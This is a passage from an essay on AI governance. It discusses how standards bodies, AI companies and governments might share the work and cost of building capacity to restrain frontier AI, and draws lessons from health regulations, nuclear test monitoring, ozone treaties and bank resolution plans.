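ISO and IEC treat consensus as reached when no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, even if some members still disagree. A draft standard must also pass a vote, with at least two-thirds of the committee's voting participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. If 24 participating countries vote, 17 for and 7 against, the draft fails because 29 per cent oppose it, even though more than two-thirds support it. It would pass if one of the opposing countries changed sides.

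JTC 21 is exceptionally large. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended its meeting in Norway in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Another 1,000 or more specialists worked in the national committees that follow its work. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the experts come from industry, society and academia. But a large company can usually afford to pay for more experts' time than a charity can. The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint from people who had questioned the Commission about the mix of experts in JTC 21 and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC.

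### A judgement or a bargain

Suppose a committee has to write a rule about when developers must pause training. One country wants them to pause if a model fails any of ten tests, another wants a limit of three failures, and a third wants no limit. They eventually agree that "the developer shall define an appropriate threshold". Every country accepts this wording but none thinks it is the best rule, so it is hard to call it the committee's own judgement about how dangerous a model may be.

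Experts on a standards committee persuade one another, and working through comments on each draft gives them a chance to remove contradictions. If the evidence strongly favours one test, the committee may adopt it because its members are convinced. Consensus works least well on questions about restraint, because the members' employers would gain or lose a lot from the answer.

The delays to the AI Act's standards show who can make decisions for the wider organisation. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and expected them by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026. In *What happened*, adamleonsmith attributes the delay partly to the need to build consensus in a large and diverse committee.

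CEN and CENELEC (2025) then announced that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, they would publish drafts without the usual formal vote if they did well in public enquiry, the stage at which national members and others can comment. Remaining comments would have to wait for the next version. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, also describes strict time limits for resolving comments. The leaders of several AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*.

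CEN and CENELEC acted as agents when they saw that their procedure was getting in the way of their goal and changed it over the objections of people doing the work. So CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC are group agents and, to a modest degree, moral agents. They can judge whether a process is fair, whom it leaves out and whether it is too slow for the danger it is meant to address. Courts have occasionally held standards bodies liable for their own conduct. A committee such as JTC 21 is a much weaker candidate for agency, because it does little except through its members' agreement.

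A standards body can therefore have a duty to start work on a shared measure of AI progress, pay for experts who have no employer to support them, and tell governments promptly if its members are deadlocked. It is much harder to say that a committee has a duty to reach the right answer. It would be easier if the parent body appointed an independent panel to publish its own reasoned opinion whenever members could not agree, without needing votes from the companies or countries affected.

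NIST already works more like such a panel, since its officials can reach a conclusion without a vote of outside members. But it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which in 2025 renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST is an agent within a larger agent, like a department within a company. Its leaders can have duties to test models honestly and to say when they lack the means to do so. If the administration cuts the centre's staff or tells it to stop testing, the US government is mainly responsible for the failure. Congress could give NIST more independence by writing the centre's tasks and budget into law.

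## How the duty should be divided among companies, governments and standards bodies

OpenAI, the US government and the International Organization for Standardization can all have duties, but that does not settle which of them should pay for inspectors or write the tests. Climate ethicists have argued about a similar division for decades and, according to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, have largely converged on three principles: payment should come from those who caused the problem, from the wealthy, and from those who benefited from causing it. For AI, it also matters who holds authority and who has made a promise.

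### Causing the risk and profiting from it

If whoever creates a risk must deal with it, frontier developers owe most of the money for building the capacity to restrain frontier AI. An auditor could split the cost of monitoring the world's frontier training compute according to use, so that a company using 40 per cent of the compute would pay 40 per cent of the cost.

This principle is hard to apply to climate change because many polluters are dead and others could not have known that their emissions did harm. *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Caney, 2010) argues that people who can afford it should cover what such polluters cannot fairly be asked to pay. AI companies have much weaker grounds to object, because there are only a few of them, they can raise huge sums, and their own leaders have described the danger in public.

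Robert Goodin observes that whoever caused a problem may be unable to fix it. Causal responsibility is therefore a better guide to who should pay for the capacity to restrain frontier AI than to who should build it.

Making those who benefit pay would extend the duty to chip makers and investors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* points out that someone can benefit from emissions and still be very poor. Similarly, a village clinic that drafts its letters with a chatbot benefits from frontier AI, but it would be unreasonable to charge it for chip inspections. A tax on the profits from AI chips would raise money while avoiding that problem, but it would not settle who does the work.

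The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought responsibility was shared more widely. Her "social connection model", set out in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), uses the example of clothes made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt breaks no rule, and her purchase alone changes almost nothing, but she takes part in a system that keeps factories dangerous. Young thinks all participants share a forward-looking responsibility to change the system, which they can do only by working together. How much each should do depends on their power over the system, how much they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to an already organised group.

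The AI race resembles Young's example because chip makers fill orders and investors buy shares without breaking any rule. Her emphasis on power would put a lot of responsibility on chip makers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, so a single firm could do a lot by building location checks into its products. Standards committees have less power, but they already have members, staff and meetings.

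Young was reluctant to blame people who fail to take up this kind of responsibility. In a foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who has a responsibility and never acts on it eventually becomes guilty of that failure. Nussbaum seems right. A chip maker with no location checks in 2026 may have a good excuse, but that excuse will no longer be enough if it still has none in 2030.

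### Authority, promises and unwilling governments

Governments have a strong claim to decide what companies must do, because they can bind companies that disagree and voters can remove them. In *Agents of Justice* (2001), the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls bodies with this role "primary" agents of justice, which decide how to put principles of justice into practice and assign tasks to everyone else. Companies are usually "secondary" agents, which contribute mainly by obeying the rules.

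This arrangement fails if a state is too weak to make the rules or does not want to. O'Neill thinks people should then look at what companies and charities can actually do. She also rejects the assumption that companies can care only about profit.

The US government has the power to regulate AI but has mostly been unwilling to. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled and that President Trump has dismissed calls for it. This may change after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Until then, on O'Neill's account, a company cannot excuse its lack of a stopping procedure by saying that no law requires one. But companies cannot do everything the government leaves undone, since Anthropic, for instance, cannot make Google admit an inspector.

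In 2014 the political theorist Simon Caney applied another of O'Neill's distinctions to climate change. A first-order responsibility is to cut emissions or bear the cost of doing so. A second-order responsibility is to get others to do their part, such as through taxes, subsidies or regulation. An AI company that lets evaluators in meets a first-order responsibility, and a legislator who makes its rivals do the same meets a second-order one. Belfield's proposal to bar countries without certified AI rules from importing advanced chips would also serve a second-order responsibility.

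The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes negative second-order duties, which are duties not to obstruct other people's efforts. A company with excellent safeguards would still violate such a duty if it paid lobbyists to defeat a sensible inspection bill.

Caney later argued in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (2016) that these responsibilities depend on what each agent has the power and opportunity to do. One example of an opportunity in that work is a power plant nearing the end of its life. A data centre under construction is a similar opportunity for AI, because its owner can probably install monitoring equipment more cheaply before it opens.

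A company's own promises may also give it a duty. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits the company to help a rival instead of racing it if the rival is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and is close to reaching artificial general intelligence first. That commitment could be a basis for restraint, though OpenAI would presumably judge which projects qualify.

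### Who should go first

In September, Amodei divided the work of pacing into three steps according to who has to take part:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The US and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

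He added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order. When Amodei restated the plan in November, he changed the second step to one that democratic governments and industry would take together, which gives governments a larger role.

This division mostly assigns duties by ability, since a company can admit evaluators on its own but can't negotiate with China. It also lets companies start before governments do, as Schulman urged when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The best reason for companies to go first is that they can act faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

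In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies politics and technology, says he thinks companies should not be setting the pace at all. He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf also disputes Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines.

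Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator at the next desk earns a fifth of that, she will probably apply to Anthropic. If Anthropic's own backers pay her as much as Anthropic pays its staff, she depends on the people she is supposed to check. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

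Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and Stanton reports that in November Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. But Karpf's point about money is a good one, and it suggests that the companies paying for evaluators should not choose them. A government could charge AI companies a fee and hire the evaluators itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it oversees.

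OpenAI would give governments more of the work. In June it published a blueprint for a federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test frontier models before release and independent auditors would check large developers every year. Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint depends on things that do not exist yet, including ways to measure recursive self-improvement and certified assessors. She concluded that "much of that building falls to policymakers" and not to OpenAI.

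Khan identifies two gaps that could weaken the law. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If companies planned to release ten models in a year and the centre had enough staff to test only six in time, the other four could reach the public without a finished test. The law would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did this before the federal tests were ready, there would be a period with neither state laws nor federal tests covering those risks. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

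OpenAI reasonably wants elected governments to make these decisions. But Khan notes that the government lacks the model access, testing methods and specialist staff it would need, and companies have all three. So even if governments should run the tests, companies have a duty to help them learn how. Khan thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

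Standards bodies could help with definitions, which Khan also found missing. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several of its rules depend on it. Agreeing on definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but officials still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident in June 2026. A government should therefore write a provisional definition and replace it when a standards body agrees on a better one.

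Lifland and colleagues think governments should probably regulate their own companies before seeking an international agreement. They had earlier published a plan in which the international agreement came first. They now argue that the US government could make American companies pace their work almost immediately, although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. They suggest several rules it could use:

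- a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable;
- a requirement to spend, for example, 70 per cent of compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety work whose code and results the company publishes, which would leave 5 per cent for everything else;
- a ban on using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended;
- a limit on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors judging whether each company stays below it.

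The example risk limit of 1 per cent a month is less strict than it sounds, because it amounts to about 11 per cent a year.

Lifland and colleagues argue that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. This is their reply to the objection that China would catch up if the US restrained its own companies first. Their argument is plausible while Chinese companies depend on American work, but less so as those companies make more discoveries of their own. The better argument for acting domestically first is that the US can do it without anyone else's consent, and an international agreement would need national inspectors anyway. Lifland and colleagues still want to move to an international arrangement as early as possible.

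People also disagree about who should run that arrangement. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the power to certify the most dangerous systems, and to restrict them if necessary, should belong to a body with wider legitimacy, with the United Nations involved. It would also give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central part in setting testing standards. People who face a danger should have a say in how others control it, so this is a good argument about who should help write the rules. It is less convincing about who should start, because the UN cannot inspect American or Chinese data centres unless those governments agree. Belfield would begin with a network of allied countries' AI safety institutes and develop it into an international agency. In 2024 he expected this to take years or decades.

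### When some companies refuse to pay

Suppose five equal companies each owe 20 units of money to an evaluation fund that needs 100. If two refuse to pay, the other three could pay 20 each and leave the fund 40 short, or pay about 33.3 each and fund it fully.

If five companies should split a bill of 100 equally and two refuse to pay, the philosopher Liam Murphy would say that the other three still owe only 20 each, because nobody has to do more than they would if everyone did their part. David Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, also thinks justice requires only a fair share, though there may be humanitarian reasons to give more. Paying extra could also encourage more companies to refuse. L. Jonathan Cohen worried that people will be more tempted to contribute nothing if they know others will make up the difference. A third refusal would raise the bill to 50 for each of the two remaining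 companies, and a fourth would leave the last company to pay all 100. The companies that refused could spend their savings on getting ahead of those that paid.

If two of the five companies refuse to contribute, the main argument for the other three paying 33.3 each instead of 20 is that the danger is just as great as before. Paying 20 each would raise only 60, and if that is too little to produce a usable test, the three companies will have wasted their money.

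In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) imagines two children drowning in a pond near two adults, each of whom could easily save one. One adult does nothing, and the other just barely manages to save both. Finley thinks the adult who does nothing treats the rescuer unfairly, but that the principle requiring her to save both children does not. Similarly, the two companies that refuse to pay would wrong both the public and the three companies that cover for them, and they would still owe 20 each. If a court or regulator later collected the 40, each of the other three could get 13.3 back, and all five would have paid 20 each.

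If one of the two companies that refused changed its mind, each of the others would pay 25 instead of 33.3. So neither can say that its refusal made no difference because the other refused too. Finley argues that this excuse fails even when it is true. Suppose six children are drowning and each of three swimmers can save at most three. One swimmer saves three while the other two watch. Either of those two could say that if he had helped and the other had not, she would still have had to save three. Finley compares the two who watched to voters, each of whom helps a candidate win even if no single vote decides the election.

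Finley defends a duty to make up only some of the shortfall, and leaves open how much. In *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011), Keith Horton examines whether it is unfair to ask for more than a fair share. According to Finley, Horton thinks the objection to contributing extra gets stronger as the extra grows. That seems right, since a rich company may reasonably be asked to go from 20 to 33.3, but probably not to 100. *The limits of nonideal duties* partly defends Murphy's view. It argues that fair shares can support duties to third parties at least as extensive as a duty to make up the shortfall, but also limit those duties.

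How much each company pays should also depend on what the money is for. If the fund develops tests that every company can use, the three companies should pay 33.3 each, provided they can afford it. If it pays for evaluators to work inside each company, 20 each is enough. The missing 40 would have paid for evaluators at the two companies that refused, and those companies may not let evaluators in no matter who pays.

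Caney lists other responses when some people don't do their part, such as aiming lower or changing those people's incentives, and thinks the right one varies from one agent to another. The three companies could build a smaller fund, though the tests it paid for would detect less. It would be better to ask the government to collect 20 from all five. If the government refuses or takes too long, the three should pay for the shared tests themselves and keep pressing for the law.

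### Matching each task to a body

These principles conflict less when paying, building and deciding are treated as separate tasks. The companies that create the risk should pay most of the cost, whoever has the skills or access should build the tools, and governments should make the rules that bind everyone. Promises can add to a company's duty, but a company that has promised nothing still has to do its share.

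| Capacity | Body best placed to supply it | Why that body | Who must act if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures for stopping a training run | Each AI company | It creates the risk and has authority over its staff | Legislatures, by making them a condition of training large models |
| Embedded evaluators | AI companies give access and pay; governments choose the evaluators | Companies create the risk; governments have authority and more independence | Companies, by admitting independent evaluators voluntarily; legislatures, if companies refuse |
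| Disclosure of compute use | AI companies | Only they have the full figures | Governments, by requiring it; cloud providers and chip makers, by reporting sales |
| Tests and danger thresholds | Government testing centres, with technical help from companies | Authority to set thresholds; companies have the skills | Companies willing to fund shared tests; other countries' testing centres |
| Shared definitions and measures of progress | Standards bodies | It is their role, and they are already organised | Governments, with provisional definitions |
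| Counting and inspecting chips | Governments that host data centres | Authority over the sites | Data-centre owners, by admitting private auditors |
| Location checks built into chips | Chip makers | Ability, and profit from the sale of chips | Governments, through export licences |
| Equipment that tells training from ordinary use | Chip makers and data-centre owners, with public money | Ability | AI companies and charities, by funding prototypes |
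| Legal power to stop training | National legislatures | Authority | State legislatures, within their powers; companies, by binding themselves in contracts |
| Checks that rival countries are complying | The US and China | Only they can open their own sites | Other governments and the UN, by proposing terms and neutral inspectors; companies, by preparing their sites |

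## What happened when states were obliged to build monitoring and response capacity

Governments have accepted duties to build capacity in other fields. In 1985 they agreed to study the ozone layer, two years before they restricted any of the chemicals that damage it. The ozone agreements are probably the most successful environmental treaties ever made. In 1996 governments agreed to build a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, which scientists had been planning for twenty years, and they have nearly finished it. In 2005 they agreed to build systems for detecting and containing disease outbreaks, but most missed the deadline.

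### The duty to detect and contain disease

After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted new rules on epidemics, the *International Health Regulations* (2005). Article 5 requires each state to develop the capacity to detect, assess and report dangerous outbreaks, and Article 13 requires the capacity to respond to them. States had to develop both "as soon as possible but no later than five years" after the Regulations took effect, which for most states meant June 2012.

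This is a clear example of a duty to build capacity. Another article requires a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that could become an international emergency, but a government without working laboratories may never detect such an event.

Each government had to pay most of its own costs. WHO had to help any state that asked, but the states promised to help one another raise money only "to the extent possible". A state that showed a justified need and a plan could extend its deadline by two years, and by up to two more in exceptional circumstances. The Regulations set no penalty for missing the deadline.

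WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015) gives the results for 193 states.

| | June 2012 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had the required capacities | 42 | 64 |
| Received an extension (2012) or asked for a second one (2014) | 118 | 81 |
| Neither | 33 | 48 |

By their own account, 22 per cent of states met the deadline, and 33 per cent had the capacities more than two years later. At that pace, the last state would have had them in about 2029. Some of the 48 states that said nothing may have been ready, but WHO's review committee also doubted the quality of states' self-assessments.

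The committee recommended granting every request for a second, "exceptional" extension, including any that arrived later. It also complained that states were focusing on extending deadlines instead of expanding their capacities.

Governments gave many reasons for the delay, including shortages of money and staff, natural disasters and, in one case, three decades of conflict. The committee found that some ministries wrongly thought the work belonged to the health ministry alone, and that the offices responsible for contacting WHO often lacked authority. War is a good excuse for not having enough laboratories, but giving a reporting office enough authority costs very little, so a peaceful government has a much worse excuse for not doing it.

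The committee met while Ebola was spreading through West Africa, where it eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Rich countries had already begun to offer more help. According to Legge (2025), the US was funding health security work in 30 countries under an international programme that began in 2014.

In 2016, WHO introduced voluntary outside evaluations, in which foreign and local experts score a country's capacities from 1 to 5. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* found an average score of 2.70 across 96 countries evaluated between 2016 and 2019. A score of 2 means limited capacity and 3 means developed, so the average country was still short of "developed" years after the deadline.

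Reporting has improved more clearly than performance. Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* that 191 of 197 states sent WHO a self-assessment in 2025. But when WHO asked governments to confirm reports of possible health threats, they answered only 61 per cent of its 255 requests within the 24-hour limit set by the Regulations. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 add a mechanism to coordinate funding and a committee on implementation, though 11 states rejected the amendments.

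### Whether prepared countries did better in COVID-19

COVID-19 tested these capacities, and the early results were discouraging. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for differences such as age and income, and found no meaningful link between a country's preparedness scores and either its infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted one another and their government had fewer infections. If this link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40 per cent of infections.

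Well-prepared countries may have appeared to fare worse against COVID-19 than they did because they counted more of their cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this and for age. It measured preparedness using the Global Health Security Index, an independent scoring of countries. A 10 per cent higher score was associated with a death rate about 16 per cent lower in the first 100 days after a country's first case. Over the first 300 days, the death rate was about 10 per cent lower, but that result was barely distinguishable from no effect.

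Undercounting cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues also used estimates that corrected for it. The two teams looked at different periods and adjusted for different factors.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries and found fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 in those with higher preparedness scores. The link was weaker among countries at a similar stage of economic development, so a high score may partly reflect wealth and good governance. But scores for early detection were still associated with fewer deaths in 2021, which is some evidence that this particular capacity helps.

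The capacities may also have been more useful against diseases other than COVID-19. The study of 96 countries found that higher scores from outside evaluators were associated with lower death rates from other infectious diseases but predicted little about COVID-19. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research covering 2010 to 2016, in which 10 per cent higher capacity scores were associated with 14 to 20 per cent fewer cross-border disease threats.

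These are all correlations, so we can't tell from them how the same countries would have fared without the duty. They do show that a country can have laboratories and plans but use them badly. The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index and then had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. A government could similarly have excellent AI inspectors and ignore their warnings.

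In 2014, WHO's review committee recommended that states study how they performed in real outbreaks instead of relying on checklists. An AI regulator could follow this advice by holding drills, such as ordering a company without warning to halt a training run and timing how long it takes.

### A network built before the ban took effect

Work on detecting nuclear tests began long before governments agreed to ban them all. On 22 July 1976, a disarmament conference in Geneva decided to set up a group of scientific experts, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). The group studied how countries could share seismic data, which record ground vibrations. Scientists from rival countries could work on the problem without their governments first promising to stop testing.

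The group organised three international trials, in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Participating countries sent data from their own stations to shared centres, and the scientists learned what went wrong. The third trial became fully operational on 1 January 1995, while governments were negotiating the treaty. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most advanced of the planned technologies, largely because of the group's work.

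The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which followed in September 1996, requires the system for checking compliance to be ready by the time the treaty enters into force, a date governments did not know. They gave the work to a single organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, which collects annual dues from all signatory states, roughly according to their ability to pay. A state that falls more than a year behind can lose its vote.

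The CTBTO started with nine staff in March 1997 and had 80 monitoring stations by 2005. By 30 June 2025, it had installed 301 of the planned 321 stations and certified 292 of them (CTBTO, 2025). The full plan also includes 16 laboratories, for a total of 337 facilities, and the CTBTO (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of them are running.

The stations use four methods. Seismic stations record vibrations from underground explosions, and analysts can locate an explosion by comparing when its vibrations reach different stations. Other stations detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. The fourth kind samples the air for radioactive material, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. Two weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, for example, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon.

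The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, even though it was unfinished. This record is weaker evidence that the network would detect tests a country tries to hide, because nobody can count any explosions it missed.

The treaty is still not in force. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports that 178 states have ratified it, but it cannot take effect until all 44 states on a special list do so, and nine have not. The nine include the US, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty is in force, no country can use it to demand an inspection on another's territory.

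Governments were probably willing to pay for the network partly because it committed them to little. A country that pays for a station can still refuse to ratify the ban, and it gets information about its rivals and useful data on earthquakes. The network is an encouraging example for people who want to build the means of restraining AI now and argue about using them later, but it also shows that governments can spend decades building such means without ever agreeing to be bound by a ban.

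### Research on the ozone layer, then limits on chemicals

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985, before they had proof of how badly chemicals were damaging the layer. Its preamble mentions "the need for further research and systematic observations" ("The World and Japan" Database, 1985). Each state that joined had to cooperate in this research and observation according to its means. The Convention set no deadline or level of funding and did not restrict any chemical.

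In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, using measurements that went back to the 1950s. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required developed countries to halve their consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These chemicals were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of them had ten more years to comply.

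The duty to do research came too late to explain this success. The Antarctic measurements began decades before the Convention, which took legal force only in September 1988, a year after governments had agreed on the Protocol. The Convention's main early contribution was diplomatic. It gave governments a framework to which they could add binding limits, and at the conference that adopted it they also agreed to work towards a protocol on CFCs.

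Continued monitoring became more valuable once there were limits to enforce. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica in 1987 helped confirm that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone, and governments later decided to end their use instead of halving it. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years despite a worldwide ban on its production. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and the Chinese authorities acted.

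The Protocol also made staying out costly, because members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. From 1991 the Multilateral Fund, paid for mainly by developed countries, helped developing countries to comply. It supports national ozone offices, new laws and training for customs officers and technicians. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts its total funding for developing countries at $4.5 billion by June 2026. Its *2025* (2025) reports 286 projects approved that year, worth $138 million.

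Governments sometimes combined help with pressure. Russia could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline for developed countries. Other governments accepted a delay but limited Russia's CFC exports, and foreign donors helped pay to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. Every country has now joined the Protocol, and they have cut their combined use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by about 99 per cent.

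### Why the results differed

| | Health Regulations | Test-ban network | Ozone agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Each government separately | Signatories together, through one organisation | Each government, with shared research |
| Deadline | June 2012 for most states, then extensions | The day the treaty takes force | None for research; fixed dates for cutting chemicals |
| Who paid | Mostly each government, with some aid | All signatories, through annual dues | Mainly rich countries, for themselves and for much of poorer countries' costs |
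| Outside checking | Voluntary evaluations, from 2016 | The CTBTO certifies each station | Governments report their figures, and scientists sample the air |
| Consequences of failure | Mostly embarrassment | Possible loss of a vote for unpaid dues | Trade limits and possible loss of aid |
| Result | 42 of 193 states ready on time, by their own account | More than 90 per cent of 337 facilities running | About 99 per cent of use ended |

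Three cases are too few to isolate a cause, and the tasks were not equally hard. Installing 321 monitoring stations is a much smaller job than improving health services in almost every country. But steady funding seems to have mattered a lot. The Vienna organisation could hire staff and order equipment every year, while a poor country's health ministry had to find money it also needed for vaccines. The Health Regulations had no dedicated international fund comparable to the Multilateral Fund until 2022.

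Penalties are less obviously necessary. The nuclear network grew with hardly any, perhaps because one organisation had a clear task and its members could see how many stations were missing. Penalties mattered more for the Montreal Protocol, because countries had to give up something they were using.

A government that wants shared tools for monitoring AI should therefore be wary of simply telling every country to build its own by a deadline. It would do better to fund a common body to build the shared parts, and to let outsiders test the parts each country must build itself.

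### How far AI resembles these cases

AI is harder to monitor than nuclear explosions or CFCs because it is easier to keep secret. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, and CFCs spread into air that anyone can sample. A training run leaves no comparable trace abroad. Outsiders may spot a large data centre in satellite images, but they usually need access to the site or its chips to learn what it is doing.

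In this respect AI is closer to disease reporting, which depends on governments being honest when they have a reason not to be. A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism, just as a company that reports a dangerous model may lose customers. The Health Regulations partly address this by letting WHO use unofficial reports and then ask the government concerned to confirm them. An international AI body could do the same with reports from whistleblowers or researchers, and require an answer within a day. Governments failed to answer 39 per cent of WHO's requests on time in 2025, so an AI body would probably also need a way to respond when an answer doesn't arrive on time.

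AI also develops much faster. In five years, even the slowest rate of improvement in Barnett's range would cut the compute needed to train a given model by more than 99 per cent. A network that took as long to build as the nuclear one could be useless before it was finished.

However, much of the delay in the nuclear case was political, and the trials did not have to wait for a treaty. Such trials seem the easiest part of the nuclear example to copy. The US and China could each open one data centre to a joint team of engineers, who would count the chips and try to tell training from ordinary use. Both countries would learn which methods worked without having to promise a pause.

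Private companies own most of the equipment that an AI agreement would have to cover, whereas governments controlled the nuclear weapons and many of the health laboratories. The ozone agreements are the better comparison because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and governments that accepted limits then had to impose them on those companies.

Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. The American manufacturer DuPont at first opposed strict limits, but in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs, and it went on to sell replacements. A company that gives up training a more capable model has no obvious replacement to sell, so AI companies may resist limits for longer. They are also rich enough that nobody needs to pay them to comply, so an AI version of the Multilateral Fund would do more good by training inspectors in countries that have data centres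 but few experts.

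## What happened when firms and standards bodies were held to duties of preparation

Most of the organisations that would have to restrain frontier AI are private, so they may behave more like banks, oil companies and stockbrokers than like health ministries. US regulators have required all three kinds of firm to prepare for failures. American courts have also had to decide whether a standards body must compensate people harmed by its bad advice.

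### Plans for closing a bank

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress wanted large banks to be able to fail without bringing down others. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires them to write "living wills", which describe how a bankruptcy court could close the bank quickly and in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, judge the plans.

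Eleven banks filed the first plans in 2012 and revised them in 2013. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014) describes two common faults. The banks made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave in a crisis. They also failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes needed for an orderly closure.

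The agencies told the banks to simplify their legal structures, keep shared services running during a failure, and show that they could produce reliable information quickly. Banks also had to change their financial contracts so that trading partners could not cancel them as soon as a bank became insolvent. This required rivals to cooperate, and eighteen large banks adopted common terms in November 2014.

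In 2014 only the FDIC formally found that the plans were not credible. The Act lets the agencies impose penalties only if they act together, so the banks faced none. In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). They disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and neither rejected Citigroup's plan. The five banks had until 1 October to correct their plans. If a bank failed to do so, the agencies could demand more capital or restrict its growth. If it still had not complied two years later, they could make it sell parts of its business.

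Four of the five banks corrected their deficiencies. Wells Fargo corrected only one of its three, so the agencies barred it from setting up international bank entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). Once Wells Fargo submitted a better plan, the Federal Reserve (2017) announced the end of the restrictions in April, about four months after they began.

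The banks made slow progress while the agencies only criticised them, but all five corrected their plans within about a year of the joint rejection. The threat of penalties probably helped, though by then the banks also had more practice and clearer instructions. A plan that satisfies regulators may still fail in a crisis.

The bank failures of 2023 exposed other weaknesses, including a size threshold that left out a bank whose uninsured depositors the government was unwilling to let lose money. In 2018 Congress had raised the usual threshold for living wills from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, so Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, did not have to file one. It had filed its first plan under a separate FDIC rule in December 2022, three months before it failed. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when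 regulators closed the bank. The government then promised to protect all its depositors, including those with more money than the insurance covered.

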